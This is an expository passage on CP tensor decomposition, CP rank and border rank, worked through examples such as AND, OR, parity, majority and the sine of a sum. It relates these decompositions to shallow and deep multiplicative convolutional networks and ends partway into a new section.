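# Rank-one tensors and the CP decomposition as a way to understand how neural networks represent functions of many inputs

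## How a function of many inputs becomes a tensor

The CP decomposition expresses a function of many inputs as a sum of terms, each a product of functions of one input. It belongs to multilinear algebra, which extends matrices to tables with more than two indices. Psychologists and chemists began using it to analyse data decades ago, and *Tensor Decompositions and Applications* (Kolda and Bader, 2009) lists neuroscience and data mining among its later uses. More recently, researchers have applied it to neural networks, the trainable functions inside most current AI systems. A network takes in many numbers, such as the pixels of an image, and combines them into an answer. The number of product terms in the combination is one measure of how difficult this is.

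### Tables and tensors

The simplest way to specify a function is to list its values. If it has one input that can take M different values, the list has M entries. A second input turns the list into a grid, with a row for each value of the first input and a column for each value of the second. A third input turns the grid into a stack of grids. A function of d inputs with M values each has a table of Mᵈ entries. With ten inputs of ten values each, the table has ten billion entries, and an eleventh input makes it ten times larger.

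A *tensor* is a table of this sort, with any number of indices. A vector has one index and a matrix has two. The number of indices is the *order* of the tensor, so a function of d inputs has a table of order d. Kolda and Bader warn that some fields say "rank" where others say "order". For example, *Tensor Cookbook* (Rakhshan and Rabusseau, 2026) lists a vector as "a rank-1 tensor" because it has one index. In decompositions, rank means the number of terms, not the number of indices.

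Mathematicians also define tensors more strictly than as tables. *Tensors in computations* (Lim, 2021) gives three definitions: a table that changes by fixed rules when the coordinates change, a map that is linear in each of several arguments, and an element of a tensor product of vector spaces. The third definition suits functions. A function of several variables is a tensor in this sense, and choosing coordinates gives its table.

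### Products and sums of products

The *tensor product* multiplies every entry of one tensor by every entry of another. The tensor product of the vectors (1, 2) and (3, 4, 5) is the matrix with rows (3, 4, 5) and (6, 8, 10). The tensor product of this matrix with (1, 10) is a tensor of order three with twelve entries, made up of the matrix and a copy with every entry multiplied by ten. The tensor product of two functions f(x) and g(y) multiplies their outputs, giving f(x)g(y).

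The tensor product multiplies the sizes of the vectors it combines. The *direct sum* instead keeps the vectors side by side in separate dimensions, so their sizes add. For example, the direct sum of (1, 2) and (3, 4, 5) is (1, 2, 3, 4, 5), which has five entries, while their tensor product has six. For ten vectors of length ten, the direct sum has 100 entries and the tensor product has ten billion.

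A *rank-one tensor* is a tensor product of vectors, none of them zero. As a function of three inputs it has the form

f(x, y, z) = a(x)·b(y)·c(z).

Separation of variables, a method for solving differential equations, uses the same product form. The form takes little storage, since a function of ten inputs with ten values each needs only ten vectors of ten numbers, and nine multiplications recover any one of the ten billion entries. It is also restrictive, because changing x can rescale the way the output depends on y and z but cannot change the shape of that dependence. If the table holds joint probabilities, rank one means that the variables are statistically independent.

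Most functions are not like that, but one can add several such products together. A *CP decomposition* writes a tensor as a sum of rank-one tensors:

f(x, y, z) = a₁(x)b₁(y)c₁(z) + a₂(x)b₂(y)c₂(z) + … + a_R(x)b_R(y)c_R(z).

Each summand is called a *term*. With R terms, d inputs and M values per input, the decomposition requires R·d·M numbers. For the ten-input table, fifty terms require 5,000 numbers.

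Every table has a CP decomposition. For each entry, vectors that each contain a single 1 and are 0 elsewhere can be combined into a rank-one tensor that equals 1 at that entry's position and 0 everywhere else. Scaling each of these tensors by its entry and adding them all up gives the table in Mᵈ terms. One term can also reproduce a whole strip of M entries, obtained by fixing every input except the first. There are Mᵈ⁻¹ such strips, so Mᵈ⁻¹ terms always suffice, a bound that Rakhshan and Rabusseau state for tables of any shape.

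So any table has a CP decomposition, much as a general function has a Fourier series, but only some tables have a short one. For the ten-input table, the strip construction uses a billion terms of 100 numbers each, which is ten times as many numbers as the table contains. No construction can give every table a short decomposition, and a table of random numbers does not have one, because R terms contain R·d·M adjustable numbers, which cannot match every possible choice of Mᵈ entries unless R is at least Mᵈ⁻¹/d, here a hundred million.

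The *CP rank* of a tensor is the smallest number of rank-one terms that sum to it exactly. For a matrix, this is the ordinary matrix rank, which routine linear algebra can find. For tensors with three or more indices, computing the CP rank is NP-hard, and every known method can take impractically long on large cases. The CP rank can also depend on whether the terms may contain complex numbers. Kolda and Bader give a 2 × 2 × 2 tensor with CP rank 3 over the real numbers and 2 over the complex numbers. A tensor can also be the limit of tensors with lower CP rank, so mathematicians define its *border rank* as the smallest number of terms that can approximate it as closely as one likes.

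From order three upwards, the rank-one terms of a tensor are usually unique, apart from how they are arranged and how scale factors are divided among the vectors in each term. This is not true of matrices. The 2 × 2 identity matrix, for example, is the sum of (1, 0) times (1, 0) and (0, 1) times (0, 1), but it is also half of (1, 1) times (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1) times (1, −1). *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks* (Borsoi, Usevich and Clausel, 2025) gives a simple sufficient condition for uniqueness, due to Joseph Kruskal. For three inputs, collect the vectors that belong to each input. The decomposition is unique if the vectors are linearly independent for two of the inputs and no two are proportional for the third. Interpreting the individual terms depends on a uniqueness result of this kind.

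The CP decomposition was discovered several times under different names. Hitchcock (1927), in *The Expression of a Tensor or a Polyadic as a Sum*, proposed it and called it the polyadic form of a tensor, but few people noticed. In 1970 it reappeared twice in psychometrics, the science of mental measurement, where researchers had tables with several axes (subjects, objects, circumstances) and wanted to find the factors behind them. Carroll and Chang called it CANDECOMP, for canonical decomposition. Harshman (1970), in *Foundations of the PARAFAC Procedure*, a UCLA working paper in phonetics, called it PARAFAC, for parallel factors. Möcks, a brain-imaging researcher, rediscovered it in 1988. In 2000 Kiers combined the two psychometric names into CP, which also fits "canonical polyadic".

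### AND, OR and parity

Yes/no functions show how the counting works. Let each of d inputs be 0 or 1, so that the table has 2ᵈ entries.

AND is 1 when every input is 1 and 0 otherwise, so it is the product x₁·x₂·…·x_d, a single term. Each input contributes the vector (0, 1), which lists its factors at 0 and at 1. The table is zero except in the corner where every input is 1.

Parity asks whether the number of ones is even or odd. Write +1 for even and −1 for odd. Each input that equals 1 then flips the sign, and 1 − 2x is exactly the function that is +1 at x = 0 and −1 at x = 1. So

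parity = (1 − 2x₁)(1 − 2x₂)…(1 − 2x_d),

which is again one term, with the vector (1, −1) for every input. For the inputs 1, 0, 1 the product is (−1)(1)(−1) = +1, correctly, since there are two ones. By most intuitive standards parity is about as tangled as a function can be: flipping any one input always changes the output, and someone who knows all the inputs but one still knows nothing about the answer. Its CP rank is 1 all the same. (It is nonetheless hard to learn from examples.)

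OR is 1 unless every input is 0. The product (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)…(1 − x_d) is 1 exactly when they are all 0, so

OR = 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)…(1 − x_d).

OR is a sum of two rank-one terms: the constant 1, which is a product of all-ones vectors, and minus the product of the vectors (1, 0). One term is not enough. If we set all the inputs except two to 0, each term is still a single product, because the fixed inputs only contribute constants, so the number of terms cannot go up. This leaves the OR of two inputs, a matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 1). Neither row is a multiple of the other, so the matrix has rank 2. The CP rank of OR is therefore exactly 2 for any number of inputs from two upwards.

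The choice of output labels can slightly change the CP rank. If parity takes the values 0 and 1 instead of +1 and −1, it becomes one half minus half the product above, and its CP rank rises from 1 to 2. Adding a constant changes the rank by at most one, and relabelling the inputs does not change it, because that only alters the one-input functions. For twenty inputs, the full table has 1,048,576 entries, while the CP form needs 40 numbers for AND or ±1 parity and 80 for OR.

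### Inputs that vary continuously

A table of values works only if each input has finitely many of them. For an input that can be any real number, one chooses M *basis functions* of a single input, φ₁ to φ_M. They might be the powers 1, x, x² and so on, or Gaussian bumps centred at different places. Then one multiplies together one basis function per input, in every possible combination, and takes a weighted sum of the results. For three inputs,

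h(x, y, z) = Σ A[i, j, k]·φᵢ(x)·φⱼ(y)·φₖ(z),

where i, j and k each run from 1 to M. The weights A form a tensor of order d with Mᵈ entries, the *coefficient tensor*. Cohen, Sharir and Shashua (2015), in *On the Expressive Power of Deep Learning*, start their analysis of networks from this formula. Each of their inputs is itself a vector, such as a small patch of an image, and the algebra is the same.

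For example, consider two inputs, with basis functions 1 and x for the first and 1 and y for the second. The product (1 + 2x)(3 − y) expands to 3 − y + 6x − 2xy, so its coefficient matrix has rows (3, −1) and (6, −2). The second row is twice the first, so the matrix has rank 1, as expected for a function of x times a function of y. If the last coefficient were +2 instead of −2, the rows would not be proportional, so no product of a function of x and a function of y equals 3 − y + 6x + 2xy.

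The table of values is a special case. If φₖ(x) is 1 when x has its k-th value and 0 otherwise, the coefficients are the function's values. More generally, Cohen and colleagues point out that if the basis functions are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), each function of this form has exactly one coefficient tensor. Substituting a CP decomposition of A into the formula and grouping the factors by input turns each term into a product of d functions of one input, each a weighted sum of the M basis functions. A decomposition with R terms therefore gives a function with R terms, again described by R·d·M numbers. A finite basis can represent only some functions exactly. For the rest, the number of terms describes an approximation, and a better basis may give a different number.

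In a *symmetric CP decomposition*, each term uses one vector for all the inputs, as in a(x)a(y)a(z). AND, OR and parity all have symmetric decompositions. But swapping two inputs never changes the output of such a decomposition, no matter how many terms it has, so it cannot represent a function that depends on the order of its inputs. This restriction matters for networks that apply the same weights at every position.

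### Dividing the inputs into two groups

Writing a function as a sum of rank-one terms proves that its CP rank is at most the number of terms. Proving that the rank is no lower is harder, and since nobody can compute CP ranks efficiently, most proofs use matrices instead. A *matricization* divides the inputs into two groups and rearranges the table into a matrix with one row for each joint setting of the first group and one column for each joint setting of the second. Kolda and Bader illustrate this with a 3 × 4 × 2 table of the numbers 1 to 24, which becomes a 3 × 8, 4 × 6 or 2 × 12 matrix depending on which input indexes the rows.

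With x on the rows and the pair (y, z) on the columns, a single term a(x)b(y)c(z) becomes a matrix of rank one, because each entry is a row factor a(x) times a column factor b(y)c(z). A sum of R such matrices has rank at most R. The same argument applies however the inputs are divided, so *the CP rank is at least the rank of every matricization*. The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues depends on this inequality.

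For a function whose inputs are split into two groups, the analogous quantity is the *separation rank*, the smallest number of products g(first group)·h(second group) that sum to the function. It equals the rank of the corresponding matricization. Numerical analysts also use "separation rank" for the number of terms in a CP decomposition, which separates every input from the others instead of splitting the inputs into two groups. The two numbers can be very different, and researchers do not always say which they mean.

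The separation rank can depend heavily on how the inputs are grouped. For example, consider a function of four inputs, each 0 or 1, that equals 1 when x₁ = x₂ and x₃ = x₄, and 0 otherwise. If x₁ and x₂ form one group and x₃ and x₄ the other, the function is the product of two tests, one per group, so its separation rank is 1. If x₁ and x₃ form one group and x₂ and x₄ the other, the matrix has a 1 wherever the two groups agree, so it is the 4 × 4 identity and has rank 4. The CP rank is therefore at least 4. It is exactly 4 because each test is a sum of two products, so the product of the two tests is a sum of four. The test for x₁ = x₂, for instance, is x₁x₂ + (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂), which equals 1 when x₁ = x₂ and 0 otherwise.

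The bound can be lower than the CP rank. In Kolda and Bader's table, the entry at position (i, j, k) is i + 3j + 12k − 15. In each of the three matricizations, any two rows differ only by a constant, so all three have rank 2, but the CP rank is 3. Sums of two rank-one terms can come as close to the table as one likes, so its border rank is 2. The size of the matrix also limits the bound. For ten inputs with ten values each, putting half the inputs on each side gives a matrix with 100,000 rows, so the bound never exceeds 100,000, while typical tables of that size have CP ranks of a hundred million or more.

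### Trees and chains

A CP decomposition multiplies all the inputs together in one step. Two other decompositions do it in stages.

The *hierarchical Tucker decomposition* works up a tree. It combines the inputs in pairs, then combines the pairs in pairs, and so on to the top. For four inputs,

f(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) = c₁·P₁(x₁, x₂)·Q₁(x₃, x₄) + … + c_r·P_r(x₁, x₂)·Q_r(x₃, x₄),

and each P is in turn a weighted sum of r products of a function of x₁ and a function of x₂. All the P's share the same r products and differ only in the weights. The Q's are built likewise from x₃ and x₄. The matching function above fits this well: two products for the test x₁ = x₂, two for the test x₃ = x₄, and one product on top. Multiplied out into a CP decomposition, that is four terms. With sixteen inputs in eight adjacent pairs, the tree still has two products per pair and a single product at each step above, but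 the CP rank is 2⁸ = 256.

The *tensor train* takes in the inputs one after another along a chain. It assigns to each input a matrix that depends on that input's value, and multiplies the matrices in order:

f(x₁, …, x_d) = G₁(x₁)·G₂(x₂)·…·G_d(x_d).

In a tensor train, which physicists call a matrix product state, the first factor is a row of r numbers, the last is a column of r numbers, and those between are r × r matrices, so their product is one number. For the sum x₁ + … + x_d, the first factor is the row (1, x₁). Multiplying it by the matrix with rows (1, x₂) and (0, 1) gives (1, x₁ + x₂). Each further matrix adds its input to the running total in the second place, and the final column (x_d, 1) adds the last input and returns the sum. This works with r = 2 for any d, whereas the CP rank of this function is d.

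Rakhshan and Rabusseau prove that the number of numbers a tensor train must carry from one input to the next is the rank of a matricization, the matrix with all the inputs so far on the rows and the remaining ones on the columns. Ordinary linear algebra can therefore find the smallest tensor train, which is a practical advantage over CP. The size depends on the order of the inputs. In the sixteen-input matching function, a tensor train carries at most two numbers if the partners in each pair are adjacent, but it has to carry 256 in the middle if the first partner of every pair comes before any of the second partners.

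The table gives the storage for sixteen inputs of ten values each, with R = r = 10 and one output.

| Format | How it combines inputs | Numbers to store | Here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full table | not at all | Mᵈ | 10,000,000,000,000,000 |
| CP decomposition | all at once | R·d·M | 1,600 |
| Hierarchical Tucker | in pairs, up a tree | about d·M·r + d·r² | about 3,000 |
| Tensor train | one by one, along a chain | about d·M·r² | about 14,000 |

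Although the CP row looks best, the formats do not represent the same set of tensors at a rank of 10. Any CP decomposition with R terms can be converted into a tree or a chain with r no larger than R, but converting a tree or a chain into a CP decomposition can take a number of terms that grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

### Networks, and three separate questions

A neural network computes its output in *layers*. In the basic design, which Borsoi and colleagues take as their starting point, a layer receives a list of numbers, forms several weighted sums of them, adds a constant to each sum, and passes each result through a fixed nonlinear function, the *activation function*. The next layer does the same with the new list. Each number computed between the input and the final output is the value of a *hidden unit*, or neuron. The *width* of a layer is its number of hidden units,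 and the *depth* of the network is its number of layers. A shallow network has one hidden layer and a deep one has several. Training adjusts the weights and the constants. Without the activation function, several layers could compute nothing more than a single layer can, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

The most familiar activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. One hidden unit can compute the AND of d yes/no inputs by adding them, subtracting d − 1, and applying the ReLU. Two units can compute OR as ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1), where s is the sum of the inputs. Neither calculation multiplies one input by another. Some researchers study networks whose hidden units do multiply. A shallow network with R such units is exactly a CP decomposition with R terms, so the smallest sufficient width is the CP rank.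 For ordinary networks the connection to tensors is looser, and one has to work it out for each architecture.

Even an exact relation of this kind shows only whether a network of a given size can represent the function, meaning that suitable weights exist. A theorem can establish this without any training. The relation does not show whether the network can learn the function from data. Training usually starts from random weights and changes them step by step to reduce the errors on a finite set of examples. It may never reach suitable weights, or it may fit the examples and then fail on new inputs. The relation also does not show whether a trained network that gives the right answers computes them through the products in the decomposition. Very different weights can produce the same outputs, so finding out requires examining that network's hidden units.

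## Which functions need few product terms and which need many

The CP rank depends only on a function and its inputs, so mathematicians can study it without considering a neural network. For almost every table of function values, the rank is about as large as counting free parameters suggests. Many functions that people write as formulas need far fewer product terms, for reasons that vary.

### Counting free numbers

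A table with three inputs of ten values each has 1,000 entries. Each term has three vectors of ten numbers, but only 28 of these 30 numbers are free, because multiplying one vector by a constant and dividing another by it leaves the product unchanged. Thirty-five terms have only 980 free numbers, so fitting an arbitrary table takes at least 36 terms, which have 1,008.

Having enough free numbers is sufficient for almost every table here, though it does not guarantee a solution in general. All complex tables of a given size, except a set of zero volume, have the same CP rank, called the *generic rank*. For M × M × M tables, Borsoi and colleagues give it as M³/(3M − 2), rounded up, which is 36 for M = 10. The formula fails for M = 3, where the generic rank is 5 rather than 4. Random real tables can have one of several CP ranks, each with positive probability. The smallest of these *typical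 ranks* equals the generic rank; for 2 × 2 × 2 tables, the typical ranks are 2 and 3. No table needs more than twice the generic rank, so 72 terms are enough for any 10 × 10 × 10 table.

For ten inputs of ten values, nine of each term's 100 numbers are redundant, which raises the earlier bound from 100 million terms to about 110 million. This bound holds for almost all tables, but we can't use it to tell whether a particular table needs that many terms. The tables people care about are also far from random.

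### The sine of a sum

The function sin(x₁ + … + x_d) is a wave that runs along the diagonal. For two inputs, the angle-addition formula expands it into two product terms, sin x₁ cos x₂ + cos x₁ sin x₂. Applying the formula repeatedly for d inputs gives every product of sines and cosines with an odd number of sines. There are 2ᵈ⁻¹ of these terms, which is four for three inputs and 512 for ten.

Beylkin and Mohlenkamp (2002), in *Numerical operator calculus in higher dimensions*, used this function to test a program that searches for short sums of products. The program found a sum with only d terms, which led them to a new identity:

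sin(x₁ + … + x_d) = Σⱼ sin(xⱼ) · ∏ₖ≠ⱼ [ sin(xₖ + αₖ − αⱼ) / sin(αₖ − αⱼ) ].

The numbers α₁ to α_d are free, as long as no denominator is zero. For three inputs, choosing 0°, 60° and 120° gives

sin(x + y + z) = 4/3 · [ sin x · sin(y + 60°) · sin(z + 120°) + sin(x + 120°) · sin y · sin(z + 60°) + sin(x + 60°) · sin(y + 120°) · sin z ].

At x = y = z = 30°, each of the three products is 1/4, so the total is 1, which is sin 90°.

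For ten inputs, the identity has ten terms and the textbook formula has 512. The textbook formula uses only sines and cosines as factors, which are orthogonal (the average of their product over a full period is zero). The identity uses shifted sines, which are not orthogonal to one another. In *Algorithms for Numerical Analysis in High Dimensions*, Beylkin and Mohlenkamp (2005) give a simpler example of the same effect, a sum of two products in which each factor of the second product is the sum of two orthogonal functions. Taking every factor from one orthogonal set requires multiplying out the second product, which gives 2ᵈ terms.

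Complex numbers shorten the sum further. Since sin s = (e^{is} − e^{−is})/2i, and the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, two terms are enough for any number of inputs. Complex terms help much less when there are only two groups of inputs, because two real products can replace each complex product g·h, whose real part is (Re g)(Re h) − (Im g)(Im h). *On the numerical rank of radial basis function kernels in high dimension* (2017) gives this short proof. Expanding a product of d complex factors in the same way gives 2ᵈ⁻¹ real products, which is the textbook formula again.

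### Functions of distance, and functions that stay expensive

A Gaussian of the distance r from the origin is a single product term, because exp(−τ(x₁² + … + x_d²)) is the product of the factors exp(−τxᵢ²). So if a sum of R Gaussians approximates a function of r, it does so with R terms for any number of inputs. Beylkin and Mohlenkamp apply this to powers such as 1/r, the form of the gravitational and electrostatic potentials. The function 1/r^α is proportional to the integral over all t of the Gaussians exp(−r²e^{2t}) weighted by e^{αt}. The integrand falls off quickly in both directions, so a sum over evenly spaced values of t comes close to the integral. For distances between δ and 1 and a fixed relative error, the number of terms grows like log(1/δ) and does not depend on d. On a cube of fixed side, the longest distance grows like √d, so the number of terms grows like log d.

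Smoothness does not explain these savings. Beylkin and Mohlenkamp examined an existing theorem that the error falls quickly as terms are added if the function has enough derivatives. For d inputs and k derivatives, the constant in the theorem is at least (d!)²ᵏ, and the proof needs at least d! terms, which is 3,628,800 for ten inputs. The theorem did not lead them to a useful class of functions that need few terms, and they wrote that they had no characterisation of the functions with short sums.

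Some functions that matter in physics need many product terms. In quantum mechanics, the function that describes d electrons must change sign whenever two electrons swap places. The simplest such function is a determinant, which the usual formula expands into d! products. A matricization with half the electrons on each side gives a lower bound on the number of products needed. It writes the determinant as a sum of products of smaller determinants, one for each way of choosing half of the d one-electron functions. These products are linearly independent, so the CP rank is at least 252 for ten electrons and 184,756 for twenty. Beylkin and Mohlenkamp avoid long sums by storing a short one that does not change sign properly, and computing with a measure of size that depends only on the part of it that changes sign properly.

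### Large terms that nearly cancel

The plain sum x₁ + … + x_d has d terms as written, since each xᵢ is a product in which all the other factors are 1. de Silva and Lim, in *Tensor rank and the ill-posedness of the best low-rank approximation problem*, prove that no exact decomposition is shorter. Two terms can nevertheless come as close as one likes:

x₁ + … + x_d ≈ [ (1 + hx₁)…(1 + hx_d) − (1 − hx₁)…(1 − hx_d) ] / 2h, for small h.

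Subtracting the second product from the first cancels the constants and the h² terms, leaving 2h times the sum plus a remainder of order h³. For the inputs 1, 2, 3 and h = 0.01, the two products divided by 2h are about 53.055 and 47.055, and their difference is 6.0006. The border rank of the sum is therefore 2.

Majority, which is 1 when at least two of three yes/no inputs are 1, behaves in the same way. An exact decomposition with three terms is

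majority = ⅓ · [ (3 − 2x₁)x₂x₃ + x₁(3 − 2x₂)x₃ + x₁x₂(3 − 2x₃) ],

and its two-term approximation is

[ ∏(xᵢ + h(3 − 2xᵢ)) − ∏xᵢ ] / 3h.

With h = 0.01, each factor of the first product is 0.03 when its input is 0 and 1.01 when its input is 1.

| Inputs equal to 1 | Majority | First product / 3h | Second product / 3h | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.001 |
| one | 0 | 0.030 | 0 | 0.030 |
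| two | 1 | 1.020 | 0 | 1.020 |
| three | 1 | 34.343 | 33.333 | 1.010 |

The largest error is 0.03. Reducing h to 0.001 cuts it to 0.003, but the two numbers in the last row grow to about 334 and 333. The approximation improves only because increasingly large terms cancel more exactly.

Beylkin and Mohlenkamp measure this problem with a *condition number*, the square root of the summed squares of the terms' sizes, divided by the size of the function. For majority it is about 0.9 for the exact three-term form, 24 for two terms with h = 0.01, and 236 with h = 0.001. Rounding errors grow in proportion to it, so a smaller h reduces the approximation error but increases the rounding error. In double-precision arithmetic, which keeps about sixteen digits, the two errors balance when 3h is near 10⁻⁸, so the two-term form of majority is accurate to about eight digits at best.

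Adding a few terms can reduce the cancellation, because more accurate derivative formulas use more points, each of which adds a term, and allow a larger h. Beylkin and Mohlenkamp prove that, even with rounding, the number of terms needed for a sum over d inputs grows only like log d, as long as the required accuracy is well within the machine's precision. Their 2002 paper extends this to sums over all pairs of inputs, which as written have d(d − 1)/2 terms. They proved both results for operators, such as the one that gives the energy of d electrons, but the algebra is the same for functions. For a simplified model of 30 electrons, they computed the lowest-energy state in a few hours on a desktop computer, and estimated that a direct method would take about 10⁸⁰ operations.

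The sine identity can also suffer from cancellation. With ten inputs and evenly spaced α's, the condition number is about 7, but it grows without limit as two of the α's approach each other. Beylkin and Mohlenkamp's program reached an error of 0.055 with a condition number of 130,000 when limited to nine terms. Continuing from that result with ten terms, it reduced the error to about 0.0001 and the condition number to 19,000. Adding an eleventh term, which the identity does not need, reduced the error to below 0.000001 and the condition number to 130.

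### When no best approximation exists

Majority has no closest two-term approximation, because a smaller h always gives a closer one and the limit needs three terms. This never happens for matrices, but De Silva and Lim show that it happens for tensors of every order from three upwards, however distance is measured. Tables with no best two-term approximation fill a positive volume of the space of all three-input tables, so they aren't rare exceptions. A best one-term approximation always exists. Whenever sums of R terms converge to a tensor of higher CP rank, at least two of the terms grow without limit.

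For three inputs with two basis functions each, one calculation shows which functions behave like this. The coefficients form two 2 × 2 matrices, A and B, one for each of the first input's basis functions. The determinant of the mixture sA + tB is a quadratic in s and t. If the function is a sum of two terms with different first factors, one mixture removes the first term and another removes the second. Each leaves a matrix of rank one, whose determinant is zero, so the quadratic should be zero at two different ratios of s to t. De Silva and Lim use the discriminant of this quadratic, a polynomial that Arthur Cayley discovered in 1845, to classify all 2 × 2 × 2 tensors. The table classifies four functions this way, with sine and cosine as the basis functions for the last one.

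| Function | det(sA + tB) | Real ratios that give zero | CP rank | Border rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | −s(s + t) | two | 2 | 2 |
| Majority | −t² | one, repeated | 3 | 2 |
| x + y + z | −s² | one, repeated | 3 | 2 |
| sin(x + y + z) | −s² − t² | none | 3 | 3 |

The last row confirms that Beylkin and Mohlenkamp's identity uses as few real terms as possible for three inputs, because two real terms cannot come arbitrarily close to the sine. Two complex terms can equal it, because the determinant vanishes at the complex ratios t = ±is.

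De Silva and Lim argue that settling for a good approximation does not help when no best one exists. They ask, "what is the 'approximate solution' an approximation of?" They add that a computer will return an answer anyway, and that this answer will be numerically unstable. Beylkin and Mohlenkamp fix the accuracy first, look for a small number of terms that reaches it, and penalise large terms. De Silva and Lim's objection is much weaker if the size of the terms is bounded. A best approximation with R terms then always exists, because some sequence of ever better approximations converges to one of the same form. But that best approximation depends on the bound chosen.

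### Finding the number of terms

Computing the CP rank is NP-hard. Johan Håstad proved this in 1990 by converting 3SAT puzzles into tensors. A 3SAT puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c", each with three variables, and solving it means choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause is satisfied. A puzzle with n variables and m clauses becomes a tensor of size (n + 2m + 2) × 3n × (3n + m), whose CP rank is at most 4n + 2m exactly when the puzzle has a solution. For example, a puzzle with three variables and two clauses has a solution exactly when its 9 × 9 × 11 tensor has CP rank 16 or less. Håstad's result covered rational numbers and finite number systems. Hillar and Lim (2009), in *Most Tensor Problems are NP-Hard*, observed that his argument uses only the basic rules of arithmetic, so it also holds for real and complex numbers. They also proved that finding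 the best one-term approximation is NP-hard, even though it always exists.

These results concern the worst case. For a particular function, it may still be possible to find a short sum, as with the sine, or to prove a lower bound with a matricization.

For a function of two inputs, x and y, one test for the number of product terms uses a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the function differentiated i times by x and j times by y, with i and j starting from 0. *Dodgson Condensation and Vaporisation* (2026) proves that if the determinant of the first r rows and columns is nowhere zero and the determinant of the first r + 1 is zero everywhere, the function is a sum of exactly r products. For sin(x + y), the 2 × 2 determinant is −sin²(x + y) − cos²(x + y) = −1. The 3 × 3 determinant is zero because differentiating a sine twice gives minus the sine, which makes the third row minus the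 first. So sin(x + y) is a sum of exactly two products. For a function of more inputs, holding all but two constant and applying the test gives a lower bound on the CP rank.

The condition that the smaller determinant is nowhere zero matters, as the paper shows with a counterexample. It constructs a smooth function that equals a bump in x times e^{my} near x = 3ᵐ, for infinitely many m, and is zero in between. Near any point the function is at most one product, but the whole function is not a finite sum of products. Functions that equal their Taylor series near every point cannot switch from one product to another in this way.

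### When the terms are unique

In a decomposition with R product terms, each input has R vectors, one per term. The input's *k-rank* is the largest k such that every set of k of these vectors is linearly independent. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026) gives Kruskal's condition for N inputs: the decomposition is unique, up to order and scaling, if the k-ranks add up to at least 2R + N − 1.

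The two terms of OR pass the uniqueness test. Each input contributes the vectors (1, 1) and (1, 0), so every k-rank is 2. The k-ranks of N inputs therefore sum to 2N, which is at least N + 3 when N ≥ 3, so OR of three or more inputs has no other form as a sum of two products. The complex form of sin(x₁ + … + x_d) passes for the same reason, with e^{ix} and e^{−ix} as its vectors.

The decomposition of the same function into d real terms does not meet the condition. Every shifted sine is a weighted sum of sin x and cos x, so no k-rank can exceed 2, and the k-ranks add up to at most 2d, while the condition requires 3d − 1. A decomposition that fails the condition can still be unique, but this one is not. The α's can be chosen freely, so the sine has infinitely many decompositions into d real terms, although it has only one into two complex terms.

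Counting parameters predicts this freedom for small d. Three terms on a 2 × 2 × 2 tensor have twelve free numbers and only eight entries to match. With five inputs, the five terms have only 30 free numbers for 32 entries, but the α's are still free. So a function with special structure can be an exception to a rule that holds for almost all tensors.

For 10 × 10 × 10 tensors, Kruskal's condition guarantees uniqueness for at most 14 terms, but Borsoi and colleagues report newer results in which almost every sum of up to 34 terms has a unique decomposition. Beylkin and Mohlenkamp concluded from the sine that demanding uniqueness is not natural, and they did not need it because they used the terms only to calculate. Anyone who wants to interpret individual terms has to check whether the function's decomposition is unique.

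### The choice of inputs

The function uv is a single term in the inputs u and v. If the inputs are instead x₁ and x₂, with u = x₁ + x₂ and v = x₁ − x₂, the same function is x₁² − x₂², which takes two terms. Its coefficient matrix in the basis functions 1 and x² has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), which are not proportional. The number of terms changes by more for the sine of a sum, sin(x₁ + … + x_d), which is the single term sin s if s = x₁ + … + x_d is one of the inputs.

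Relabelling yes/no inputs left the CP rank unchanged, and de Silva and Lim prove that recoding each input separately never changes it, as long as each recoding is reversible. Beylkin and Mohlenkamp point out that this covers the Fourier transform, which can be applied to one input at a time. Only a recoding that mixes inputs can change the number of terms.

Recoding the inputs can change the CP rank greatly. The matching function of sixteen yes/no inputs, which is 1 when the two partners in each of eight pairs are equal, has CP rank 256. If we replace the second partner in each pair with a new input eᵢ that is 1 if the partners differ and 0 if they agree, the function becomes (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)…(1 − e₈), which is one term. An unrestricted recoding can even do the whole computation itself. The majority of three inputs equals 1 for exactly four of their eight settings, so one can reversibly recode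 them as three new inputs, the first of which is the majority.

Merging inputs also reduces the number of terms. If we treat each pair in the matching function as one input with four values, the function is again a single product. Beylkin and Mohlenkamp do something similar for electrons, treating the three coordinates of each electron as one input. But merged inputs need longer vectors. If we merge all d inputs into one, every function is a single term whose vector is the full table of Mᵈ entries.

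## Shallow and deep networks that multiply

The size of an ordinary neural network is only indirectly related to CP rank, but Cohen and colleagues designed a family of image classifiers for which the relation is exact. These networks, called *convolutional arithmetic circuits*, only add and multiply after the first layer. A shallow one is a CP decomposition and a deep one is a hierarchical Tucker decomposition, with each network weight equal to a number in the decomposition. Theorems about tensors decomposed in these ways therefore also apply to what the networks can represent.

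### How the networks compute

The input is a list of N vectors, x₁ to x_N, each describing a small patch of an image. For a 32 × 32 colour image with a 5 × 5 patch around every pixel, N is 1,024 and each vector has 75 numbers. The output is a score for each class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer.

The shallow network works in four steps:

1. It applies M basis functions, which can be Gaussians or ordinary neurons, to every patch. This gives N·M numbers φₖ(xᵢ).
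2. At each position it computes R different weighted sums of the M numbers there. The sums with the same label across all positions form a *channel*, so there are R channels of N sums each.
3. It multiplies together the N sums in each channel, which leaves one number per channel.
4. For each class, it computes a weighted sum of these R products.

Each sum in step 2 depends on a single patch, so each product in step 3 is a rank-one term, a product of functions that each depend on one patch. Step 4 takes a weighted sum of R such terms for each class, so each class's coefficient tensor has a CP decomposition with one term per channel. The classes share the same R terms and differ only in the weights.

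The deep network starts with the same two steps, but then multiplies only neighbouring sums in each channel, the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on. This halves the number of positions. The next layer computes new weighted sums across the channels at each remaining position and again multiplies neighbours. With 16 patches, four such layers reduce the positions to 8, 4, 2 and then 1, and the class scores are weighted sums of the channels at that last position. These successive pairings form the tree of the hierarchical Tucker decomposition.

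Standard convolutional networks have the same layout. They also merge neighbouring values channel by channel, a step known as *pooling*, but they usually take the maximum or the average instead of the product.

### Two inner products

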